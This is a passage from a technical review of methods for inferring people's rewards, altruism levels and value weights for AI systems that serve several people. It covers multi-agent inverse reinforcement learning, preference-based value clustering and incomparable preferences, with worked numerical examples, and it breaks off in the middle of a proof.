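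Agreeing on the objectives leaves the problem of scale. If we mix the fast and careful demonstrators' rewards equally, the combined speed weight is 0.55, and the delivery robot follows the compromise policy B. Now triple the fast demonstrator's reward. Their best policy is the same as before, but the equal mixture becomes

$$\frac{3\times 0.8+0.3}{3+1}=0.675$$

and the robot switches to the hurried policy A. Researchers can pick a scale by convention, and the one built into EPIC would give 0.54 here. A convention can't establish whether the fast demonstrator really cares three times as much. Random mistakes seem to offer a clue, because people should choose more consistently when more is at stake for them. But if we triple someone's rewards and divide their β by three, they behave exactly as before. A consistent person may care a lot or may just be careful.

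### Other people's rewards as objectives

Villin and Dimitrakakis study a case in which the objectives are other people's rewards. Person i has their own reward $r_i$, which depends on the situation and on their own action, and an *altruism level* $\lambda_i$. In a group of n people, they act on the total

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

At an altruism level of 0, a person is indifferent to the others. At 1, they value the others' average reward as much as their own, so two people at this level have identical aims. At −1, they want to reduce the others' average reward as strongly as they want to increase their own, which puts two such people in pure conflict. For a pair, a positive level is equivalent to ordinary weights on the two rewards, with a level of 0.5 putting a third of the weight on the other person's. Negative levels represent spite, which the non-negative weights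 used so far can't express.

The choice of partner matters, as a small example shows. When Ana works with Ben, who values a finished soup at 1 point, she acts as if it were worth 1 point. She may value the soup at 1 point herself and be indifferent to Ben, or she may value it at 0.5 and have an altruism level of 0.5. When she works with Carl, who doesn't care about soup, she acts as if it were worth 0.5. If she cares equally about both colleagues, her own value for the soup and her altruism level must both be 0.5.

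The full problem is harder because nobody's rewards are known at the start and everyone reacts to everyone else. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each group has settled into a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, given what the others do. The randomness in these choices again helps narrow down the rewards. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that a single equilibrium without such randomness can fit many sets of rewards, including some that would make the situation a different kind of game.

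Both papers state that randomness leaves a single equilibrium for each set of rewards, but this is true only when there is enough randomness. If two people each earn a point for keeping to the same side of a corridor, a one-off encounter has three equilibria once β exceeds 2. This makes predictions from the inferred rewards less certain, though it doesn't undermine inferring those rewards from observed behaviour.

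The main theorem concerns n + 1 people who work in groups of n. If we observe each person in two groups that differ enough to pass the rank test, we can identify everyone's altruism level exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. Changing a person's colleagues helps in the same way as changing the environment, because it changes what is likely to happen after each of that person's actions. Three groups can be enough, which for three people working in pairs means observing every possible pair.

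Villin and Dimitrakakis start their proof from a wrong value for Ana's altruism and check whether a change elsewhere could hide the error. A change in her long-run values can't hide it, because the rank test allows them to shift only by a constant. Changing her own rewards fails because each group would require a different change, and changing her colleagues' rewards fails because it would alter how they behave. Villin and Dimitrakakis rule these out one at a time and then conclude that no combination works either, which is the least secure step in the argument.

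The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same β and that we know it. This settles the problem of scale by treating equally consistent people as if they cared equally about what is at stake. Without this assumption, we couldn't separate rewards from altruism by observing only Ana and Ben. We could double Ben's rewards, halve his β, double his altruism and halve Ana's, and both would behave as before. Adding a third colleague, Carl, could reveal the change, because Ana's halved altruism would also apply to him and his rewards haven't doubled. But this works only if Ana is equally altruistic towards everyone, which Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for simplicity. If she could care more about one colleague than another, we couldn't tell whether Ben's rewards were large or she cared more about him.

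### Inferring both from recordings

The rank test can rarely be checked on real data, so Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers. They propose two methods. The *direct* method starts with a guess at everyone's rewards and altruism, computes the resulting equilibrium, and scores the guess by how probable it makes the recorded actions. This is slow, and it assumes that people are in equilibrium.

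The *policy-first* method begins by estimating which policies each group might have been following. It then scores rewards by how close those policies come to being optimal:

$$p(R\mid\pi)\propto p(R)\,e^{-c\,\Delta_R(\pi)}$$

Here p(R) is the probability of the rewards before seeing any data, c sets how strictly we expect people to be near-optimal, and the gap Δ measures how far they fall short. One version of Δ, the *imitation gap*, is the most any person could gain by changing their policy. The other, the *stability gap*, compares each person's policy with the noisy best response to what the others are doing. The stability gap takes less computation. In the main test, the policy-first method took 384 seconds with it, compared with 6,200 seconds for the direct method.

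That test used randomly generated games with 512 states, played by groups of three drawn from four simulated agents. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split across all four possible groups. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

| Method | Altruism error, one group | Altruism error, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, stability gap | 0.352 | 0.024 |
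| Policy-first, imitation gap | 1.431 | 0.392 |
| Direct | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| MAMQL | 0.855 | not tested |
| MAAIRL | 3.313 | not tested |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two earlier multi-agent methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL (an extension of AIRL), to the altruism model, but not to several groups. With the stability gap, using data from four groups instead of one, with the same total amount of data, reduced the error in altruism about 15-fold and the error in people's own rewards about sevenfold.

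The direct method, however, did almost as well with one group, presumably because its prior assumptions supplied the extra information. This advantage didn't carry over well to four-player games, where inference from a single group was very difficult. Both methods depended on prior assumptions about rewards, and much less on those about β. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made nearly all rewards equally likely in advance, the estimates of people's own rewards became no better than random guesses. The theorem may guarantee an answer in principle, but with realistic amounts of data, these methods need to start with a reasonable idea of what rewards look like.

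### When kindness backfires

The second experiment used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. This version had 3,420 states and three simulated chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The first chef earned a point for delivering soup, the second for cooking it, and the third for both. All were either indifferent or slightly hostile to their colleagues, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they sometimes got in each other's way.

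Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings and then replaced one chef with an AI partner. They gave the partner altruism levels from −8 to 8, far beyond the range in the recordings, and let the remaining chef pursue their own true reward. They compared what this chef earned with what the chef would have earned alongside a partner that knew everyone's true rewards.

| Method | Altruism error | Own-reward error | Error in the chef's earnings |
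|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

A clone of the recorded behaviour had an error of 0.548 in the last column, as expected, since its altruism can't be adjusted. The policy-first method with three pairs came close to the ideal partner across the whole range, even though no chef acted kindly in the demonstrations.

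With MAMQL, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef, and sometimes made the chef worse off. A small example suggests how this can happen. Suppose that Ben values a finished soup at 0.2, his colleague values it at 1, and Ben's altruism level is −0.25. His total for the soup is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so he mildly obstructs the cooking. If we mistake this total for Ben's own reward, we conclude that he dislikes soup. A partner designed to help Ben will then prevent soup, and the more altruistic we make it, the more it will deprive him of something he wants.

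MAMQL learned from only one pair of chefs, so the fairest comparison is between the two versions of the policy-first method. Learning from three pairs instead of one cut the error in the chef's earnings by a factor of 13. The one-pair version had a fairly low altruism error, so accurately estimating how much someone cares about others doesn't guarantee that we know what they want for themselves.

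These results are good evidence that varied partners help when the model is right. In both experiments, simulated agents followed the altruism formula exactly and knew one another's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that people's altruism may depend on context and that people may not know what others want. People in a real kitchen could easily violate both assumptions, and nobody has yet shown how much less accurate the estimates would be.

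If the separation works with people, it would matter for systems that serve several of them. Suppose a robot maximises the sum of Ana's and Ben's totals, and Ana's altruism level is 0.5 while Ben's is 0. Ben's own reward then counts 1.5 times and Ana's counts once, so she loses influence because she is kind. If her level were −0.25 instead, Ben's reward would count only 0.75 times, and the robot would be acting on her spite. A designer who knows each person's own reward separately from their altruism level can have the robot maximise the sum of those rewards instead. That is a moral choice, and some people would object to it because concern for others, such as a parent's for a child, is hardly a distortion.

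### Values or mistakes

All of these methods assume that people pursue their rewards reasonably well. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what we can infer without that assumption. It splits any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. Different combinations of the two can predict the same behaviour. Someone who always follows policy A may be a fairly good planner who mostly values speed, but they could also be a perfect planner whose only goal is to do exactly what they did, a perfectly bad planner with the reverse goal, or someone who acts out of habit and has no goals.

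Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, won't work here if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three strange explanations are all within a small constant of the simplest one possible by this measure. They argue that a realistic account, with human goals and particular human biases, probably needs a longer program.

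The altruism model has the same problem. Suppose we reverse the sign of everyone's own rewards and make β negative, so that people favour whatever is worst for them. The long-run values also change sign, and because the choice probabilities depend only on β times those values, every group behaves exactly as before. The altruism levels don't change either. No rearrangement of colleagues could rule out this explanation, and the theorem excludes it only by requiring β to be positive.

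Economics offers a less far-fetched case. Kang shows that econometricians and machine-learning researchers use the same model of choice but interpret it differently. Econometricians attribute unpredictable choices to momentary, unobserved changes in what people want, while machine-learning researchers attribute them to randomness in how people choose. The two interpretations are statistically indistinguishable, so we can't tell from recordings whether a driver who took the slow road had a reason or was choosing erratically.

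Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from behaviour alone. They don't see this as a reason to give up. One reply is that people make such assumptions about each other all the time. Hardly anyone, for example, would seriously think that a colleague hates everything they work for. Asking people what they want also helps, but speaking is behaviour too, so we still have to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

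Another reply is to find out how little we need to assume. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a simulated demonstrator's planner from data, assuming either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the rewards for some tasks were known. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. Villin and Dimitrakakis make a similar compromise in their policy-first method, which assumes that people are nearly optimal without specifying their mistakes. They say it is unclear whether their gap measures capture human irrationality.

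People with different values may also disagree about which assumptions are right. A driver who stops at every empty crossing may be following a rule that matters to them, or may be misjudging the danger. If we treat the stops as mistakes, the car we build for that driver won't stop at empty crossings.

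## Grouping a society by the weights its members give to values

We could show the driver who stops at every empty crossing two trips, one with the stops and one without, and ask which was safer and which they would rather have taken. The answers help to separate what the driver means by safety from how much safety matters to them. Two papers led by Andrés Holgado-Sánchez build on this distinction. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer the priorities of one agent at a time. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) infer those of a whole society and sort its members into groups. Both papers test their methods only on simulated agents.

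### Groundings, value systems and clusters

Both methods start from a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. A *grounding* defines each value by scoring how well any behaviour serves it. Here the grounding is a reward vector with one reward per value, and a run's score on a value is its total reward for that value. A *value system* is a person's overall ranking of runs, represented as a set of weights on the values. A *cluster* is a group of people who share one set of weights.

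In the study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the example of a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the less efficient route despite caring more about efficiency.

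The problem of scale also applies here. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, both sustainability scores would halve, and the same two-to-one weights would favour the city centre, with a score of −4.6 against −4.8.

### What comparisons add to demonstrations

Suppose a demonstrator can take action a, b or c, and always takes a. Any reward that ranks a highest explains this, however it ranks b and c. In the society study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call it risky to learn values from behaviour because the learned rewards may pick out the best behaviour but fail to rank the rest. A program in training needs that ranking because it starts out behaving badly and has to learn which mistakes are worse.

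As the previous section explained, demonstrators reveal more about the weights they give to values when they sometimes stray from their best action. But comparisons are more direct, because we can ask people which option they prefer.

But a comparison usually gives only an order, and the sizes of the differences matter once we add the values together. An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), includes a small example that can be adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose a fast delivery scores (1, 0) for speed and safety, a careful one scores (0, 1), and a middling one is in between on both. Someone ranks the fast delivery first, the careful one second and the middling one last. If the middling delivery scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this ranking, with totals of 0.6 for fast, 0.4 for careful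 and 0.3 for middling. If it scores (0.3, 0.7), the scores still match every comparison on speed alone or safety alone, but the middling total always lies between the other two, so no weights can put it last. A method that fixes the grounding first may therefore choose one that makes the person's overall ranking impossible to explain. The society methods avoid this by learning the grounding and the weights together.

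The study of individual agents instead uses graded answers, which record how much better one run serves a value than another. People could supply these by rating each run on a scale. The Bradley–Terry formula converts ratings of 3 and 2, for example, to a grade of 0.73 for the better run. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of graded comparisons links all the runs, a reward that fits the grades perfectly gives every run its true score plus the same constant.

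### Learning one agent's weights

Once the grounding is established, the method infers the weights from behaviour. It starts with a guess at the weights, computes the resulting policy, and checks how often that policy takes each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights until these frequencies match the demonstrator's. Demonstrations are easier to use at this stage because they only have to determine two or three weights.

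The first test was Firefighters, where an agent handles a fire in a high-rise building. The agent's two values are *professionalism*, which means following good practice, and *proximity*, which means saving lives whatever the consequences. The grounding learned from 10,000 graded comparisons per value ranked over 98% of new pairs correctly for every set of weights tested. The method then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002.

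The second test, Roadworld, used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (slower roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The learned policies chose the same routes as all ten simulated drivers, but the inferred weights were sometimes wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, which still ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly.

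Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so different weights can fit the same routes. The firefighters also acted somewhat randomly, while the drivers always took their best route, and this difference probably mattered too. The wrong weights would do no harm until something changed the relationship between fuel use and travel time, such as a switch to an electric car.

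Both tests also made the task easier by giving the method the demonstrators' exact policies, which amounts to unlimited demonstrations, instead of a limited number of recordings.

### Learning a society's values together

The society method, called SVSL-P, uses no demonstrations. It shows a person two runs and asks which serves each value better, and which the person prefers overall. With three values, that makes four answers per pair, and "equally good" is always allowed. From everyone's answers it learns one shared reward vector, a set of weights for each cluster and a cluster for each person:

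1. Use an initial stock of comparisons to find a first version of the rewards, weights and clusters.
2. Let a program practise the task, each time following the weights of a cluster picked at random.
3. At regular intervals, show pairs of the resulting runs to a random group of people and collect their answers.
4. Move each person to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall preferences, then adjust the weights and the shared rewards to fit the answers better.
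5. Train the policy on the updated rewards and return to step 2.

The policy is a single adjustable network, trained with Yang, Sun and Narasimhan's algorithm from the first section. To get a cluster's policy, we run the network with the weights that cluster gives to values.

Three measures guide the learning. *Coherence* is the share of pairs that the shared rewards rank as people do when asked about a single value, averaged over people and values. *Representativeness* is the share of overall preferences that each person's cluster predicts correctly, averaged over people:

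$$\mathrm{REPR}=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J} d_j$$

Here J is the set of people and $d_j$ is the share of person j's pairs that their cluster gets wrong. *Conciseness* (CONC) is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so it is low when two clusters are nearly duplicates. SVSL-P gives priority to coherence and, subject to that, tries to minimise (1 − REPR)/(1 + CONC). It also merges clusters whose weights are almost equal.

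For the delivery robot, suppose there are three clusters with speed weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The first ranks the policies A, B, C; the second ranks them B, A, C; and the third ranks them C, B, A. Conciseness is one third, because the first two clusters disagree only about the order of A and B.

Another person, with a speed weight of 0.4, ranks the policies B, C, A. The clusters at 0.5 and 0.1 each match two of this person's three pairwise rankings, so they fit equally well by this count. But the person would get policy B, which they score at 7, from the cluster at 0.5, and policy C, which they score at 5.8, from the cluster at 0.1. The count doesn't reflect how much each pair matters. Step 3 should help, because its questions are about runs close to those the clusters' policies would produce.

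### Results with simulated societies

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested SVSL-P on two simulated societies. One had 15 agents in a smaller version of Firefighters, with three agents for each of five sets of weights. In this version, pausing to learn about the building adds a point for professionalism and subtracts half a point for proximity. The other had 28 agents, two for each of 14 sets of weights. These agents had to drive a car to a destination (*achievement*) while respecting pedestrians (*safety*) and avoiding bumps (*comfort*).

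The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. The 2025 method is the clustering algorithm from the earlier paper, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. PbMORL (preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning) doesn't form clusters, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced weights and assigned each agent to the best fit. The last column below shows the most anyone could lose, whatever their weights, by using the best of the clusters' policies instead of the best policy available.

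| Task | Method | Clusters | Representativeness | Coherence | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 2025 method | 2 | 0.915 | 0.86 | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 2–4 | 0.922 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 4–5 | 0.968 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Car | 2025 method | 1–5 | 0.771 | 0.70 | 18.6 |
| Car | PbMORL | 5–9 | 0.890 | 0.76 | 1.78 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 4–6 | 0.908 | 0.84 | 1.52 |

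The 2025 method predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences but still produced very poor policies. Their loss of 46.7 is close to the worst possible, since an episode lasts at most 50 steps and no step scores below −1. The method's rewards ranked the recorded runs well but failed when used to train policies. This is strong evidence for asking new questions during training, and it shows that high representativeness doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

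SVSL-P clearly beat PbMORL on Firefighters. In the car task, its advantage was small compared with the variation between training runs, at least for the largest loss. Its policies were usually close to the Pareto front but less often exactly on it. In Firefighters, 47% of its clusters' policies were on the front, against 41% for PbMORL. Sometimes two clusters with different weights led to the same policy.

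The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. In Firefighters, SVSL-P asked each of 11 agents to judge 300 pairs of runs every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That is 120,000 judgements per agent and 1.32 million in total, each with three answers. The car task required about 27,000 per agent, with four answers each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will have to use fewer questions. They also point out that their questions are easier to answer than PbMORL's, which ask for preferences under arbitrary weights. People can report their own priorities but can hardly be expected to answer for somebody with different ones.

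### Swiss rail travellers

The 2025 paper did use data from people, taken from a survey in which 388 travellers in Switzerland each made nine choices between two train trips. These were single choices, so there was no policy to learn. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. With one set of weights for everybody, the method correctly predicted an average of 80.7% of each traveller's choices. Grouping the travellers into three clusters, each with its own weights, raised this to 84.5%, or about one more correct prediction for every three travellers.

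| Main value | Travellers | Weight on that value | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 0.865 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.797 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 | 0.816 |

The clusters seem to reflect real differences. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost cluster but 8% of the sample, although the method had no information about trip purpose. But this also suggests that the weights may depend more on the trip than on the traveller, and a method that puts each person in one cluster can't represent weights that change with circumstances. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) proposes a model for learning value systems that change with context.

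The researchers defined the values themselves without asking the travellers, so the coherence of 1.0 isn't evidence that the travellers agreed about what the values mean. A trip counted as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If it was better in only one of these respects, which happened in 28% of cases, the method could rank the two trips either way. With a single cluster, the method put 99% of the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this resulted from this freedom. I suspect the same of the large comfort cluster. Some of its 262 travellers may be there because comfort was the only value defined loosely enough to fit choices that time and cost didn't explain.

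They also trained a single reward for all travellers that ignored the named values. It predicted 96.4% of choices, far more than the three clusters did, but its coherence was around 0.5 or lower, so it could not be used to measure time, cost or comfort. They conclude that the travellers' preferences were more complex than a weighted sum of three simple values. Memorisation may explain part of the gap in accuracy, since each traveller saw different trips and the scores seem to come from the choices used for training.

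### When people mean different things by a value

Both 2026 papers assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field with such a consensus. The assumption makes it possible to compare people, because two people who both give safety a weight of 0.6 may still have different priorities if they define safety differently. But the study of individual agents notes that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, and that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what each value means.

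The two meanings of safety for the delivery robot illustrate what goes wrong without one. Suppose seven people in ten only care that the robot hits nobody, and the other three also want it to startle nobody. One delivery scores 10 for speed and hits nobody, but makes several people jump aside. Another scores 7 for speed and disturbs nobody. The majority gives both deliveries 10 for safety, while the minority gives the first 2 and the second 10.

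A minority member who weights speed and safety equally scores the hurried delivery at 6 and the gentle one at 8.5. But if the shared grounding follows the majority, the hurried delivery counts as faster and just as safe. No weights can then make the gentle delivery better, so no cluster can represent this person's choice, however many we allow.

Coherence might not reveal the problem. If the two meanings rank half of the pairs differently, coherence for safety is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. In the car test, SVSL-P scored 0.88 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, although every simulated agent had exactly the same definitions. A score of 0.85 could therefore mean that people disagree or that the rewards need more training. Because the simulated agents share definitions by design, the simulations can't test the assumption that people do.

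The answers themselves are better evidence, because SVSL-P asks each person about each value. A researcher could calculate coherence separately for every person and look for a group whose answers about safety all depart from the shared rewards in the same way. One remedy would be to learn a separate grounding for that group, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave to future work. Another is to split safety into two values, "hits nobody" and "startles nobody". The disagreement then becomes a difference in weights, which clusters can represent, but people must answer an extra question for every pair.

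Comparing people's choices with the motivations they give for them may also help. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, found that addressing inconsistencies between the two improved estimates of people's value preferences, although their own strategy for doing so was not much better than similar baselines.

### Minorities behind a good average

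Representativeness is an average over people, so it can be high while a few people fare badly. Suppose a society has 100 members, and their clusters get 2% of pairs wrong for 95 of them and 60% wrong for the other five. Then

$$\mathrm{REPR}=1-(0.95\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.60)=0.951$$

The score would be the same if the clusters mispredicted 4.9% of pairs for every member of the society. For the five, however, their cluster predicts their preferences less accurately than random guessing would.

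SVSL-P's objective rewards fixing this. A new cluster that fitted the five as well as the other clusters fit their members would raise representativeness to 0.98, and (1 − REPR)/(1 + CONC) would fall whatever happened to conciseness. But the search may not find such a cluster, or none may exist. If the five differ from the rest in what they mean by safety, giving them new weights won't solve the problem.

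The same pattern may be present in the Swiss data, where both of the smaller clusters had lower representativeness than the large one. For the simulated societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report how much the scores varied between training runs, but not between agents. A score of 0.968 for 15 firefighters could mean that the clusters describe all of them fairly well, or that they describe 14 perfectly and one hardly better than chance. The largest loss, 0.17, is somewhat reassuring because it covers every possible set of weights, but it assumes that each agent uses the cluster policy that suits them best. SVSL-P instead assigns agents to clusters by counting pairs, and an agent in the wrong cluster could lose more. Reporting the lowest individual score beside the average would show whether this had happened.

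## Comparisons in which neither option is better

SVSL-P lets people answer that two runs are equally good, but not that they are unable to rank the two. If someone finds two deliveries equally good, making one slightly faster should lead them to prefer it, but if they can't rank the deliveries, they may still be unable to after that change. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) offers "incomparable" as a separate answer and studies what a program can learn from it. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether a rational person could give this answer.

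### The small-improvement argument

Standard utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, assumes *completeness*, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) thought this was perhaps the most questionable of the theory's axioms. Like some of the other axioms, it describes real people poorly, but Aumann also doubted that people *ought* to satisfy it, and built a parallel theory without it.

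The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* includes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which somebody could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The *small-improvement argument* concludes that the careers may be neither ranked nor equal:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
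3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. They are therefore not equally good.

Philosophers often call such options *incommensurable*. This is different from giving one value absolute priority, because a priority still ranks the options.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the argument but thinks such options can still be compared. Chang proposes a fourth relation, *parity*, alongside better, worse and equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo, for instance, may be on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, Chang considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang argues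 that a small difference in creativity can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Drago and colleagues don't distinguish parity from incomparability, and call two options incomparable whenever neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Other philosophers reject the argument. Some think that one career is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better.

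### From fixed weights to a range of weights

A person with fixed weights can never find two options incomparable, because the weights turn each option's returns into a single score, and either two scores are equal or one is higher. A slight improvement to either option also breaks a tie. At a speed weight of 0.625, the delivery robot's policies A and B both score 7, but if we raise both of A's returns by 0.2, A scores 7.2 and the person prefers it.

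Now suppose a person can say only that their speed weight should be somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Policy | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 6 | 7.6 |
| A improved (10.2, 2.2) | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| B (7, 7) | 7 | 7 |
| C (1, 9) | 5 | 3.4 |

C is worse than A and B at every weight in the range, but some weights rank A above B and others rank B above A, even after the improvement. The result is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved that whenever preferences satisfy the other standard axioms (and a technical condition on the possible outcomes), a set of utility functions represents them, and one option is at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The set may be infinite. In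 a correction to the 1962 article, Aumann (1964) found that one of its theorems was false in general but true when finitely many linear functions define the order. The robot meets this condition because the scores at 0.5 and 0.7 determine the whole ranking.

Perhaps this person has exact weights but is unsure what they are. If they think every weight in the range is equally likely and go by the average score, A and B are comparable. The average weight is 0.6, which gives A 6.8 and B 7, so they should choose B, and they should switch to A if its returns rise by 0.3. If the policies really are incomparable to them, A must improve by more than 1 point before it scores higher than B at every weight.

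Someone who can't say how likely each trade-off weight is could still be unable to choose between two policies. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision about beliefs from indecision about tastes. The distinction matters for a system that asks questions, because more information may help someone who doesn't know how often policy A passes close to pedestrians, but not someone who knows that and can't decide how much it matters.

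A robot can still act when its user can't rank the options. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a justified choice only has to be no worse than the alternatives, which here permits A or B but not C. But a series of permitted choices can leave the user worse off. The robot could switch from A to B, and later from B to a version of A with returns of (9.8, 1.8), which is also incomparable with B but worse than the original A. Broome answers that anyone who gives up A for B has also decided against every inferior version of A. A robot could follow this rule if it remembered which options it had given up.

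### A choice model with four answers

The Bradley–Terry model, which MORAL uses, gives two runs with equal scores a 50% chance each of being preferred. Someone who finds the runs incomparable and picks one at random also chooses each 50% of the time, so the model can't distinguish incomparable runs from tied ones. Drago and colleagues say the usual practice is to discard such cases. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* keeps them, but uses one label for both ties and ambiguous judgements.

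Experiments suggest that forcing people to choose between two options loses information. Drago and colleagues cite Tversky and Shafir (1992), who found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. They also cite Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), who found that people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

In Drago and colleagues' set-up, a person sees two runs and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Let $\delta_i$ be the first run's total on objective i minus the second run's, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average of these differences over the d objectives. Each answer gets a score:

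$$\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{first}}&=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i & h_{\text{second}}&=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i\\
h_{\text{equal}}&=a & h_{\text{incomparable}}&=b+\kappa\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The parameters a and b set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and κ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. The square root measures how unevenly the differences are spread across the objectives. With a single objective there is no spread, and if we also rule out the last two answers, we get the original Bradley–Terry model.

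With a = 1, b = 0 and κ = 0.5, the model gives these probabilities for single runs with the returns shown:

| First run | Second run | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | B (7, 7) | 2% | 12% | 12% | 74% |
| A improved (10.2, 2.2) | B (7, 7) | 2% | 10% | 12% | 76% |
| B (7, 7) | (5, 5) | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |

The improvement to A doesn't resolve the conflict, as the small-improvement argument requires.

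A weakness of this model is that it can treat an uneven spread as a conflict when there is none. If one run is 8 points faster than another and equally safe, it is better, but with κ = 1 the model makes "incomparable" the most likely answer. With two objectives, keeping κ below about 0.71 prevents this. With three, κ has to be below 0.61 to prevent it and above 0.31 for real conflicts to register. With four or more, no value of κ satisfies both requirements.

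### Why the fourth answer makes learning harder

A program fits such a model by minimising a *loss*, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to people's answers. Ideally the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so that a program that keeps reducing it can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, every reasonable model has at least one answer for which the loss is not convex in the differences δ. They call a model reasonable if its most likely answer is "equal" when the runs are equally good on every objective, "incomparable" when the objectives conflict enormously, and the better run when that run is enormously better on every objective.

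The proof uses a line of comparisons between two deliveries. At one end, the first delivery is far faster and far less safe than the second. In the middle, the two are equally fast and safe, and at the other end the reverse is true. Suppose all four losses are convex.

1. "Incomparable" is the most likely of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability p everywhere on the line.
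2. In the middle, "equal" is more likely than p. The two probabilities can't exceed 1 together, so p is below 1/2.
3. If "equal" kept some probability at one end, convexity would make it at least as likely there as in the middle, and therefore more likely than "incomparable". Its probability must therefore fall to zero at both ends.
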